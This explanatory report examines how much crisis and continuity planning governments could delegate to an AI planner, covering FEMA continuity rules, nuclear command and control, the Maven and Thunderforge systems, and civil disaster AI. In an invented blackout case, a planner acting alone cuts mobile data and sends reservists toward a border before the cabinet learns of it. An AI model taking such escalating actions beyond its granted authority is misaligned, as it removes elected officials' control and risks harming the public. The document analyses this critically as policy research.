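# Giving an AI planner responsibility for national stability, and what governments have said about AI in crisis decisions

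## What would it mean to make an AI responsible for national stability?

An AI planner is a system that takes a goal and a description of the situation, produces a sequence of actions, and may be allowed to start those actions itself. If built today, it would probably have at its core a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, connected to databases, sensors and other software. Making it responsible for national stability would mean using it in a government's worst emergencies, such as a war scare, an attack on the power grid, a breakdown of order in the cities, or the loss of the country's leaders. Governments have begun to use AI in parts of this work, and people disagree about how much further they could safely go.

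The phrase "responsible for national stability" leaves open how much of the work the AI would do, whether it could give orders, and who would be accountable for the result. Emergency planners and armed forces already have fairly exact terms for dividing work, authority and accountability among people, and most of those terms also apply to machines.

### Crisis management and continuity of government

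Crisis management is the set of decisions a government makes under threat, time pressure and uncertainty to limit harm and restore order. A ministry planning sea walls for the 2050s faces a threat and uncertainty, but it isn't managing a crisis because it can wait for another study. In a crisis, someone has to decide quickly what has probably happened, what to protect first, which emergency powers to use and when to give them up, and what to tell the public and foreign governments.

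The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides the practical side of this into response and recovery. Its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), the rulebook for US federal agencies, defines response as the capabilities that save lives, protect property and the environment, and meet basic needs after an incident. Recovery means the actions that bring an organization back to "operational stability". This is a modest kind of stability, in which offices are open and systems run. National stability also includes public order and peace with neighbouring countries, so it is a much harder goal to define.

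Continuity of government refers to the arrangements that keep lawful authority and essential functions going when a country loses its leaders or its capital. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018, updated 2024) distinguishes it from continuity of operations, which is a single organization's ability to keep working through a disruption. Continuity of government is also meant to preserve the legal authority of elected officials. An AI that kept the water running while nobody lawful was in charge would therefore provide continuity of operations but not continuity of government.

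Under the US continuity directive, each agency first identifies its mission essential functions, the work that follows from its legal mission and that it cannot put off even in a disruption. The national essential functions rank above these and are the ones needed to lead and sustain the country in a catastrophe. An agency function that must run without a break to support the national ones is a primary mission essential function. Every essential function has a "mission owner", an official accountable for it.

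Orders of succession determine who takes over a post. They list positions rather than people, so they stay valid when someone resigns. FEMA requires each order to include at least three positions and asks agencies to include, where possible, someone who works far from the others. The law sets the presidential line of succession, which runs from the vice president through two leaders of Congress to the cabinet (Reuters, *Who takes charge if the US president is incapacitated?*, 2026).

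A delegation of authority is a written document that gives an official the legal power to act for the head of the organization, for specified purposes. It has to state the power and any exceptions, whether the holder may pass the power on, the circumstances in which it takes effect, and what ends it. Anyone who proposes to delegate something to software can use these requirements as a checklist.

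Devolution goes further and transfers the authority and the work to other staff at another site, far enough away that the same disaster is unlikely to reach both. Because nobody has to travel, FEMA expects almost no interruption. The receiving staff train and test their equipment every year. In reconstitution, surviving or replacement staff resume normal operations at the old site or a new one. Agencies prepare for reconstitution before any emergency and carry it out alongside the emergency work. FEMA recommends that the manager in charge of it not hold another continuity role.

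FEMA distinguishes two kinds of trigger for activating the plan. With an active trigger, the White House or the agency's leaders decide to activate it. A passive trigger applies when leaders are unavailable, and staff take the required steps because events have met criteria written in advance. FEMA lists power outages and cyber incidents among the events that may call for activation. So governments already accept some action without a leader's decision at the time, but people chose the criteria beforehand and trained people carry out the steps.

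The American scheme is unsettled. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) ordered a review of all national continuity policies, including a National Continuity Policy only two months old, and described the government's various lists of functions as "overlapping and overbroad". *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a list of presidential memoranda kept by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group, shows no published replacement up to October 2025, though one memorandum was secret. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) does not name one either. It calls for command and control spread across the country's regions, so that the president can always carry out his constitutional duties, and separately for "trustworthy U.S. artificial intelligence capabilities" in modernized systems, but it states no role for AI in command. The labels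 may change, but any replacement will still have to settle what must continue, who takes over and with what powers.

### Command and control

"Command and control" refers both to a commander's exercise of authority over forces and to the people, procedures and equipment that carry it out. This double meaning is harmless in most military discussion but confusing when the subject is nuclear weapons.

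US doctrine separates authority over nuclear operations from the means of exercising it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) explains this distinction and argues that people often blur it. Nuclear command and control is the president's authority and direction over nuclear operations, which he exercises through established lines of command. NC3, or nuclear command, control and communications, consists of the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that support the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military systems feed into them or could do so.

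Shanahan lists five functions within nuclear command and control itself: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. Only one of these is the decision, so the doctrine doesn't divide neatly into command for people and communications for machines. An AI planner could do much of the planning and monitoring while the president's authority stayed the same on paper.

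Time pressure makes this worse. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. A state might plan for this because it fears losing its missiles on the ground, but it must then trust its sensors. Shanahan notes that leaders may have only minutes in such a scenario, whereas in others they could deliberate for days or weeks. A leader with days can ask where a report came from and get a second report.

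### What "responsible" can mean

In ordinary speech, being responsible for something can mean at least three things: having the task of doing it, having the power to decide about it, or having to answer for how it turns out. FEMA distinguishes these fairly well. A continuity program manager is responsible for running the program day to day, a delegation of authority confers legal power, and a mission owner is accountable for a function.

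Among people, whoever has a task usually also answers for its failure, or at least someone in the same chain of command does. Sometimes the two senses of responsibility are separated in public. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off nationwide for more than four hours. "I don't take any responsibility for Friday's ground stop", President Trump told reporters, according to an Associated Press report in Head Topics' *Mullin Defends Government Plane Flight to LSU-Texas Game After FAA Ground* (2026). He was refusing to answer for the failure; nobody supposed that he had the task of looking after the FAA's routers. The Senate Democrats who demanded an explanation from his administration were arguing about the same sense of the word.

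An AI planner would, by design, separate the task of keeping a nation stable from the power to act and from answerability for the results. A government can give software a task by buying and installing it. Giving it power requires a legal act, and existing American delegations give power to officials. Answerability is even harder to assign to software, because answering for a decision means explaining it and then bearing consequences such as dismissal, a trial or a lost election, and it is unclear what any of these would mean for a program. Serious proposals can therefore only involve giving an AI the task and some amount of power.

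### Five levels of delegation

The amount of power comes in degrees, and five levels are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the planner does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gathers reports, summarizes them, estimates what is going on | Think of the options and decide |
| Recommend | Proposes options and ranks them | Choose one, or reject them all |
| Draft the plan | Writes a full sequence of orders, ready to send | Approve, amend or refuse |
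| Act unless stopped | Announces each action and then starts it | Watch, and halt what they object to |
| Act alone | Starts actions without waiting for anyone | Set the goal beforehand and review the results |

A planner that only informs, recommends or drafts is a decision-support system, meaning software that shapes what a decision-maker sees or considers but does not make the decision. Soldiers and engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action, and "on the loop" when a person watches and can stop it. An "act unless stopped" planner has a human on the loop, and an "act alone" planner has no human in either position.

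Levels of autonomy describe an AI planner less well than they seem to. Most people would say that a minister who signs an eighty-step plan is in the loop, but she has approved a document, and arguably not each action in it. The levels also apply to actions more than to systems. The same planner could switch power lines on its own but only provide information for decisions about troops.

### A three-day blackout

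An invented case shows what is at stake at each level. Early one January morning, an entire country loses power. Engineers find commands in the grid's control logs that no operator remembers sending, and suspect a cyberattack. By the second day, the batteries at mobile phone masts are running down, hospitals depend on diesel generators, and crowds in several cities are breaking into shops and fighting the police. On the third day, a neighbouring state moves troops towards the border and calls it an exercise. Until power returns that night, the cabinet does not know whether an attack or a bad software update caused the blackout, whether the neighbour was involved, or why it moved its troops.

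Realistically, a cabinet in the invented country would have no proof of an attack, but good reasons both to suspect one and to doubt it. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reported widespread public fear of a major attack after a run of American outages in November 2026, while officials said they had no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious. Days after the halt to flights, the transportation secretary still could not say exactly what had overloaded the network, according to IBTimes UK's *Mullin Heads to Congressional Hearing After Historic FAA Ground Stop and Questions*. The recent record of blackouts also points towards accidents: POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026) sorts 15 major events into categories such as equipment failure, unstable voltage and extreme weather, with no category for cyberattack. But the fear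 has official backing, since President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment in August 2026, as Mondaq's *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks Of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026) describes.

Suppose first that the planner may only inform ministers. It combines grid readings, hospital fuel stocks, police reports and satellite images of the border, and tells them that an attack is 70 per cent likely. Ministers decide everything else, but the estimate affects how they interpret other evidence, so a photograph of troop columns on exercise looks like part of an attack already under way.

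If the planner is allowed to recommend, it also ranks courses of action, such as imposing a night curfew in four cities, giving hospitals priority for diesel, sending reservists to the border now, or calling the neighbour's defence ministry first. Ministers make the decision, but they choose from the planner's list. At three in the morning, they are unlikely to choose an option ranked ninth if they have to scroll down to see it.

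An AI planner asked to draft the plan would write all of it, including the order in which power stations restart and districts regain electricity, the emergency decree, the police rosters, the call-up of reservists and the message to the neighbouring country. Having one system plan everything is attractive because the parts depend on one another. The army's trucks, for example, can use only the diesel left after hospitals are supplied. This also means that a minister who removes the call-up may disrupt several other parts of the plan, and if she has only an hour left, she may well sign it unchanged.

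Under "act unless stopped", each order goes out after, say, ten minutes unless an authorized minister objects. On the second night the phones are failing, and the software can't distinguish a minister who agrees from one whose phone is dead. FEMA's passive triggers also allow action when leaders can't be reached, but staff then follow steps that people wrote and rehearsed in calmer times, whereas the planner would have composed its orders that night.

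A planner that acts alone restarts the grid, cuts mobile data in a district where people are rioting, and sends the reservists, and the cabinet finds out afterwards. This might be worthwhile for the grid, because speed could save lives in hospitals and engineers can often reverse a bad switching order. Sending the reservists can't be fully undone, because the neighbouring country will have seen them move and may respond with more troops of its own. That would be escalation, a step that raises the intensity or stakes of a conflict, and a program would have taken the first step. A sensible government would be unlikely to choose the same level of autonomy for every action.

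### Taking the decision and shaping it

Whether an AI may take the final decision and how far it may shape a decision that a person takes are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The first is about whether to allow "act unless stopped" and "act alone". The second arises at every level, including the lowest.

Shanahan applies the distinction to nuclear weapons. He welcomes the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must keep control of the decision to use them, but he thinks a ban on automated launch is the relatively easy part. He worries more that AI in sensors, intelligence work and conventional forces will give leaders false confidence in what they are told, possibly without their knowing that AI was involved. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would add to the danger, and he expects it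 to be strongest under the stress and haste of a crisis. At a minimum, he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options.

This is a practitioner's judgement, and he offers no experiment to support it, so the size of the effect is unknown. His reasoning does hold in the blackout, though. A law that reserved every order to the cabinet would completely settle the first question, but on the third evening the ministers would still have one estimate of who caused the outage, one assessment of the troops at the border and one finished plan, all from the same machine.

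## How far do governments already use AI to plan for crises?

Governments use AI mainly at the two lowest levels of delegation, to inform and to recommend. Armed forces run software that combines intelligence reports and suggests which weapon to use against which target. Civil agencies use AI to forecast floods and map damage. The US military has also paid for a system at the next level up, meant to draft operational plans. Most of what the public knows about the military systems comes from officials who favour them and companies that sell them, so there is much better evidence that these systems exist than that they work.

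### Maven

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for command and control. It grew out of a 2017 project to automatically identify objects in drone video. Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Palantir's demonstrations show Maven drawing on more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Yellow boxes on the screen mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places not to strike. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a weapon and munition for each target.

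Maven therefore informs and recommends. Palantir maintains that its software makes no decisions about lethal force and that people choose and approve the targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian account of a Reuters report. Palantir is a supplier describing its customers' behaviour, which is hard for outsiders to judge because the software works so fast. In March 2026 the head of the agency then overseeing Maven said that it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One army corps reportedly used it to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations an hour between them, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. That calculation combines a claimed top speed with a reported staffing level, and real units may work far more slowly, but a signature alone wouldn't show how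 long someone had spent reviewing a target.

Maven has spread quickly. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, which gives it a protected budget line for several years. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. He also said the Pentagon was extending it to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. The National Guard also responds to floods and riots at home, so this could bring Maven into domestic emergencies, although Mazol did not explain what the Guard would do with it.

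Maven's newer uses are closer to crisis planning than targeting is. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that the Pentagon now also uses Maven for logistics, supply chains, the readiness of forces, budgeting and simulation. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had replaced as many as ten separate computer systems. This is convenient for staff, but more of what a commander sees now comes through one piece of software. If Maven wrongly shows a fuel depot as full, staff may no longer have a second system to check it against.

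NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement from the NATO agency that made the purchase, lists intelligence, targeting and planning among the system's purposes. NATO bought the system only six months after stating what it needed. That August, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre trained selected staff so that it could bring Maven into the exercises it directs, according to the centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025).

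How much NATO relies on Maven is less clear. A representative of its military headquarters told Janes, a defence publisher, that nine member nations were already using Maven and that it was contributing to real operations. But a vice admiral, describing the installations at NATO commands in Belgium and the Netherlands, told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". These accounts document a purchase, installations and training, but they don't describe an alliance crisis in which commanders depended on the software.

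### The war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is the clearest public case of AI use in an actual crisis. At a conference covered by Harper, Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Maven had made it possible to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials have thus said openly that Maven was used in the war, but their figures measure volume and don't show how many targets the software proposed first, how often people rejected its suggestions or how often it was wrong.

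The role of large language models is less clear. tportal reports that Maven contains Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safety restrictions. So a language model was part of software that the military used in the war, but that doesn't mean anyone used the model to choose a target. It could have been used to summarize shipping reports for a logistics officer, for example.

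Logistics staff were also experimenting with AI during the war. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technical experts worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies. The resulting prototypes included AI bots, but they may never enter routine use. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference in September 2026 that the department was good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains well enough to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. Preparing for a war of that length is much closer to an AI planner's job than finding a missile launcher is.

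The most serious open question is whether anyone used Maven to identify a school in Iran as a target. On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. US military investigators said that American forces had probably fired it. More than 120 House Democrats then put the question about Maven to the Pentagon, which had still not released its findings when witnesses discussed the case at a later congressional hearing.

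Whether AI played any part in the strike is therefore unknown, and only the Pentagon can settle it. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the school had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An outdated target list could explain the strike, whether or not an AI system drew on it.

### Software that drafts plans

Thunderforge is the most ambitious planning project the US government has publicly described. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) calls it a prototype to speed up large-scale military planning. The American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to be its first users.

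The military's requirements put Thunderforge at the "draft the plan" level. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the software should find patterns in large volumes of planning information, draft operations plans and orders, and play out alternative courses of action in automated wargames to compare their risks. Its first tasks were to include designing campaigns and dividing resources across a theatre of war. The original request for bids called for faster planning that kept "rigor and human judgment", so staff officers would presumably still edit the drafts and commanders would sign them.

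These are descriptions of what the military wanted to buy. Evidence about what it received comes mostly from Scale AI. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) complain that American operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They propose using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to test each plan in thousands of simulations overnight. Ten months after the contract, they were still describing this as a future capability. They also expect people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". If that applied to orders as well as analysis, the software would go from drafting plans to acting unless someone stopped it.

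A later advertisement, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises "real-world results" from Thunderforge at both commands, which suggests that planners there have at least tried it. The advertisement doesn't explain how the 36 per cent was measured or what the comparison was. Even if the figure is right, it measures only the speed of planning, not the quality of the plans.

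General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, says that every commander's update opens with a "data minute" on generative or agentic AI, according to Siegel, a writer for a defence news site. In that minute, as Clark describes it, people discuss possible uses of AI, so the practice doesn't belong at any level of delegation.

Ordinary chatbots may matter more than any named project. Siegel reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the number of AI users in the department had grown by about 1.4 million in a year. ExecutiveGov lists models from Google, OpenAI and xAI on the department's internal AI site. An officer who asks one of these models for a draft evacuation plan is using AI at the "draft the plan" level, without a contract or an announcement. How often this happens is unknown.

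American officers consistently say that commanders still make the decisions. DVIDS's *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority* (2026), an official military news report, quotes Major General John Cogbill, the head of an airborne division, as saying that AI "cannot replace the command responsibility". Such statements make clear who decides, but not how much a draft from Thunderforge could shape the decision.

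### Floods, earthquakes and a pandemic

Researchers have studied civil uses of AI more openly. The European Union's Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which coordinates help between countries in disasters, asked scientists what AI could do for it. SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, responded with an evidence review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025). Eight experts wrote it in under six months, so they used a targeted selection of studies, including some that weren't peer-reviewed. They declined to rate the maturity of AI tools in general, because a flood-forecasting system that works in one river basin may fail in another.

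Forecasting is the best-supported use of AI in crisis planning. SAPEA cites evidence that AI models can predict the world's weather, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, better than the best conventional models. The evidence is strong partly because researchers can compare each forecast with the weather that followed. AI performs best on hazards that recur often in similar conditions. It can also be overconfident when conditions change, which is when emergency planners most need a warning.

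AI also works well for mapping damage. Software can examine satellite and drone images far faster than people can, and estimate within hours or less which buildings and roads a disaster has destroyed. But an image of a flooded district doesn't show how many people are trapped there without safe drinking water. AI can also search huge numbers of social media posts for reports of people who need help, though false posts remain a problem. In all these tasks, a person decides where to send help, using the information the software provides.

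The case for using AI in emergency call handling is weaker. SAPEA lists this use and cites one publication, but gives no results on how well it works. A government couldn't conclude from this that software should decide which caller gets the first ambulance.

The evidence is even weaker for using software to decide who needs help most than for using it to describe a disaster. Researchers ranked districts in Burkina Faso by social vulnerability in two ways, using the same datasets. The first method was INFORM, an index of indicators that experts chose on theoretical grounds. The second used a statistical technique to find the pattern in the data. Many of the districts ranked most vulnerable by the first method were among the least vulnerable by the second. An agency sending food could have got nearly opposite advice depending on the method, and unlike a storm forecast, neither ranking has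 an obvious event to check it against.

AI has helped to draft relief plans at least once. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the disaster-response group Rescue Global used a system from a research project called ORCHID, which combined satellite images with reports from the public. Under time pressure, responders let the software produce a first plan and refined it themselves, and the software then monitored whether the plan's assumptions still held. A review by SAPEA credits the deployment with helping to save a number of lives, but it gives no figures for how responders would have fared without the system, and one of its eight authors, Nick Jennings, had helped to develop the idea behind the system. The deployment shows that an AI planner can be useful to a relief team, but it is a single case and Rescue Global is not a government.

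The record from the COVID-19 pandemic is worse. By the end of 2020, researchers had published on more than 700 AI models for the disease. Other researchers reviewed the models for reading chest scans and found a high risk of bias in the vast majority. Some developers had taken scans of infected patients from one place and of uninfected patients from another, so a model could score well by recognizing which hospital a scan came from. Developers built these tools in a hurry during an emergency, which is also when a government would be most tempted to extend an AI planner's role.

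Some governments went further and let software act. Quarantine apps in Poland and Ukraine prompted people to send a selfie with their location to prove they were at home. Ukraine's app gave them 15 minutes. The apps were slow, sometimes crashed, and automatically reported people who had broken no rule. Officials then visited to check. On the scale of delegation, this was acting alone, although the software only filed reports. Its mistakes were tolerable mainly because the visiting officials could correct them.

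SAPEA advises against using AI where a decision involves moral trade-offs, or where a crisis is so new that no earlier data resemble it. Both conditions apply to the blackout in the invented country, where no one has records of a similar attack and someone has to decide which hospital runs out of diesel first. SAPEA acknowledges that there is little research on language models in crises, so it relies on studies of their errors in other settings. Those studies predate the models of 2026, which may make fewer such errors. The moral objection is less likely to become outdated, because it rests on who has a mandate to choose between people's interests, and better software would not change that.

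This evidence is generally weak because almost nobody has tested AI against people, or against older methods, under realistic crisis conditions. SAPEA notes that the field has no dedicated benchmarks and, unlike medicine, no tradition of randomized trials. SAPEA also found no evidence on how much human control different crisis tasks require, so a ministry choosing between the "recommend" and "act unless stopped" levels of delegation would have no body of studies to consult.

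### Has any government handed over authority?

No government in these cases has publicly given an AI authority over crisis or continuity planning. Palantir says that people approve the targets Maven suggests, and Thunderforge is a project for drafting plans. American continuity rules still give emergency powers to officials. The quarantine apps came closest to a transfer of power, since they could send an inspector to someone's home.

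The public record on military AI has large gaps. At the hearing that Military Times covered, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers instead of governments. The Pentagon doesn't have to disclose in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to a strike. Its inspector general also found that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, so the Pentagon itself may lack some of this information.

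A government that gave an AI formal power over national emergencies would find it quite hard to keep this secret for long, because it would need some legal instrument and many officials would have to know about the arrangement in order to obey the AI's orders. Informal use is probably easier to hide, since a single planner with access to an AI can have it write the first draft of an emergency plan. AI may already have shaped plans that ministers believe their staff wrote.

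## What speaks for handing crisis planning to an AI?

Advocates of giving an AI more of a government's crisis planning argue that people work slowly, can't read everything, get tired and consider few options, and that a rival state may already be using machines to do better. These points are all true to some extent, but they justify delegation only if an AI would improve planning a good deal and nothing simpler would do as well. Even advocates rarely want a machine to make the final decision. Neither side wanted that at a January 2025 debate on nuclear command, which Breaking Defense covered in *ChatNC3*. The advocates' arguments mostly support letting an AI planner inform, recommend and draft.

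### Speed

Speed matters most in missile warning. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles fired from submarines. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, worked out how the United States would use that time if Russia fired long-range missiles and the president wanted to launch on warning. Blair was a former missile launch officer and a critic of that policy.

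| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the heat of the rocket |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates; ground radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
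| 17–17.5 | The president chooses, and the Pentagon checks his identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon writes and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

If warheads start landing at minute 27, the president must decide by minute 17 to launch the full salvo of missiles before then. Launching the salvo takes five minutes, the crews need two minutes before that, sending the order takes another two, and checking the president's identity and preparing the message takes about one. Minute 17 is 16 minutes after detection, but judging the warning, getting people on the line and briefing him take nine of those minutes, which leaves him seven to decide.

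Other estimates cover different periods. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best, while The Japan Times (2017) reported an earlier estimate from Blair of at most ten. Brown, a researcher at Lewis's institute, gets 18 to 28 minutes. He subtracts only the launch procedure, which takes 12 minutes for submarine missiles and two for land-based ones, so his figure includes the time spent working out whether the attack is real.

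An AI planner could save some of the nine minutes. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued for AI in the 2025 debate, said the military should "absolutely" use software that could classify missiles and work out their flight paths any faster. Hays thinks clearer warning data could also allow longer conferences with more people. If, on a generous assumption, software judged the warning instantly and had the briefing ready when the president joined, it would save three minutes at the start and one at the briefing, giving him eleven minutes instead of seven. Finding people and connecting them would still take five minutes, and better communications would shorten that step more than better analysis would.

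Those four extra minutes would come before the best evidence arrives. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, explain that two sensors working on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must agree before American staff treat a warning as a viable threat. In Blair's timeline, the radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, and software cannot bring the missiles into radar view any sooner. The president would then have two minutes left with or without an AI. Chambers and colleagues, whose study Congress requested, concluded that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes.

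The best reply to the argument from speed is that the state sets this deadline itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general, as saying, "The system is designed for speed and decisiveness". *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (2017) traces the speed to a Cold War wish to launch land-based missiles before Soviet ones could hit them. A president willing to risk losing those missiles could wait, because submarines at sea would survive and could still retaliate.

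A declassified history from the National Security Archive (2019) shows that insiders have objected to launch on warning for decades. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told a furious meeting that the United States would never do it while he was in office. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, said it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. In 1979 William Odom, a White House adviser, wrote that the warning systems weren't good enough to rely on. George W. Bush and Barack Obama criticized the posture but kept it.

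They had reasons to keep the option of launching on warning. An attack looks less attractive if the attacker can't be sure of catching the missiles in their silos. Chambers and colleagues also warn that if the United States took its missiles off alert, a crisis could start a race to put them back on, and Russia would have a motive to strike before the Americans had finished. This objection applies to making missiles physically slower to launch. It applies less to a president who keeps them ready and privately resolves not to fire on a warning alone, although Chambers and colleagues think adversaries might find out. They also concede that the pressure to fire quickly would be high only in a massive attack, which they call extremely unlikely, and that having forces able to survive an attack reduces this pressure. A country with submarines at sea could therefore gain hours by changing its policy,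 compared with perhaps four minutes by using an AI.

The president might not get even those minutes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, warns that using AI for early detection could shorten the time for decisions as states rush to automate their responses. If each side expects the other to react faster, each has a reason to use the saved time to act sooner.

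### More reports than a staff can read

A national crisis produces far more information than officials can read. Mineiro spoke of petabytes of data in a nuclear alert. Hays describes American plans for many more warning satellites, of mixed quality, whose readings someone has to combine. During the three-day blackout in the invented country, an AI planner could read every report as it arrived and point out that two hospitals were counting on the same diesel lorry. This would extend existing practice. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches.

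Reading every report doesn't help an AI if they all contain the same error. In November 1979 a training tape somehow got into a live American warning computer and produced a false alarm. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. Somebody had to look outside that data to recognize the false alarm. A related danger is that a commander who sees only a single combined estimate may never learn that two sensors disagreed, and independent sensors are valuable because one can contradict the other.

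Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could also overwhelm leaders with a "firehose of information". Using AI to sort reports still seems sensible, as long as staff can open the originals and each sensor keeps its own display.

### Tired and frightened people

Whether the United States launches nuclear weapons could depend on one person's state of mind. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He might have to decide after being woken at three in the morning. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command staff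 mistakenly sent out a practice launch order as a real one.

An AI planner doesn't need sleep or have to win elections. It could argue against a plan that everyone in the room supports, which a junior officer might not dare to do. Chambers and colleagues list groupthink, information overload and cognitive biases among the causes of miscalculation. In a roundtable paper published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda blames misperception, human psychology, poor communication and badly aligned incentives for the Cuban Missile Crisis and other dangerous moments.

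But human judgement has also stopped false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the report because five seemed far too few for a real attack and he knew the system was new and hardly tested (Chatham House, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025). Lin argues that wisdom, compassion and mercy belong in such decisions, and that people who don't genuinely fear nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make them.

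An AI planner may still have human failings. Lin points out that large language models absorb biases from the human writing they learn from, and Slovic and Lin expect AI to amplify leaders' blind spots. How calmly such models behave in simulated crises has to be tested. A leader who puts his own survival first can also write that priority into the planner's instructions.

Practice is a less expensive way to reduce panic. Chambers and colleagues judged that preparing the president's advisers and improving the decision process would bring the most benefit at the lowest cost. They suggested annual exercises and a handbook, written before any crisis, on how each nuclear-armed adversary might behave and what information the president would need. Their main worry was that busy officials wouldn't attend the exercises.

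### More options and more rehearsals

Leaders in a crisis usually choose from a short list of options. An American president can pick a nuclear strike from a book of prepared plans or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command for another. In the blackout, a tired cabinet might think of three ways to divide the remaining fuel. An AI planner could compare thousands and simulate each one with a bridge closed, a power station failing to restart or a minister out of reach.

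The case for delegation is probably most persuasive for work done before a crisis. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable listed drafting and auditing operational plans as possible uses of AI, since software could bring together knowledge held in different departments. Lin gives the narrower example of AI working out the best route for a cruise missile before any conflict starts. In both cases, people have weeks to check the result.

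Simulations are much weaker where the outcome depends on an adversary. To simulate sending reservists to the border, the planner has to make assumptions about why the neighbouring state moved its troops and how it would respond. If those assumptions are wrong, ten thousand simulations will repeat the same mistake, and their agreement may look like strong evidence. Lin therefore thinks AI is better suited to optimization, where people can measure improvement, than to recommending courses of action, which often involves guessing what someone intends.

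### How well does AI plan and forecast?

All of these arguments depend on the planner being good at its job. AI programs can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person hours, and the European academies' review found that AI models beat the best conventional weather forecasts. The 2026 figures for Maven and Thunderforge are less helpful for judging competence because they measure only volume and speed. Participants at the 2026 roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a ministry can infer fairly little about how a model would handle a border crisis from its success at long programming jobs.

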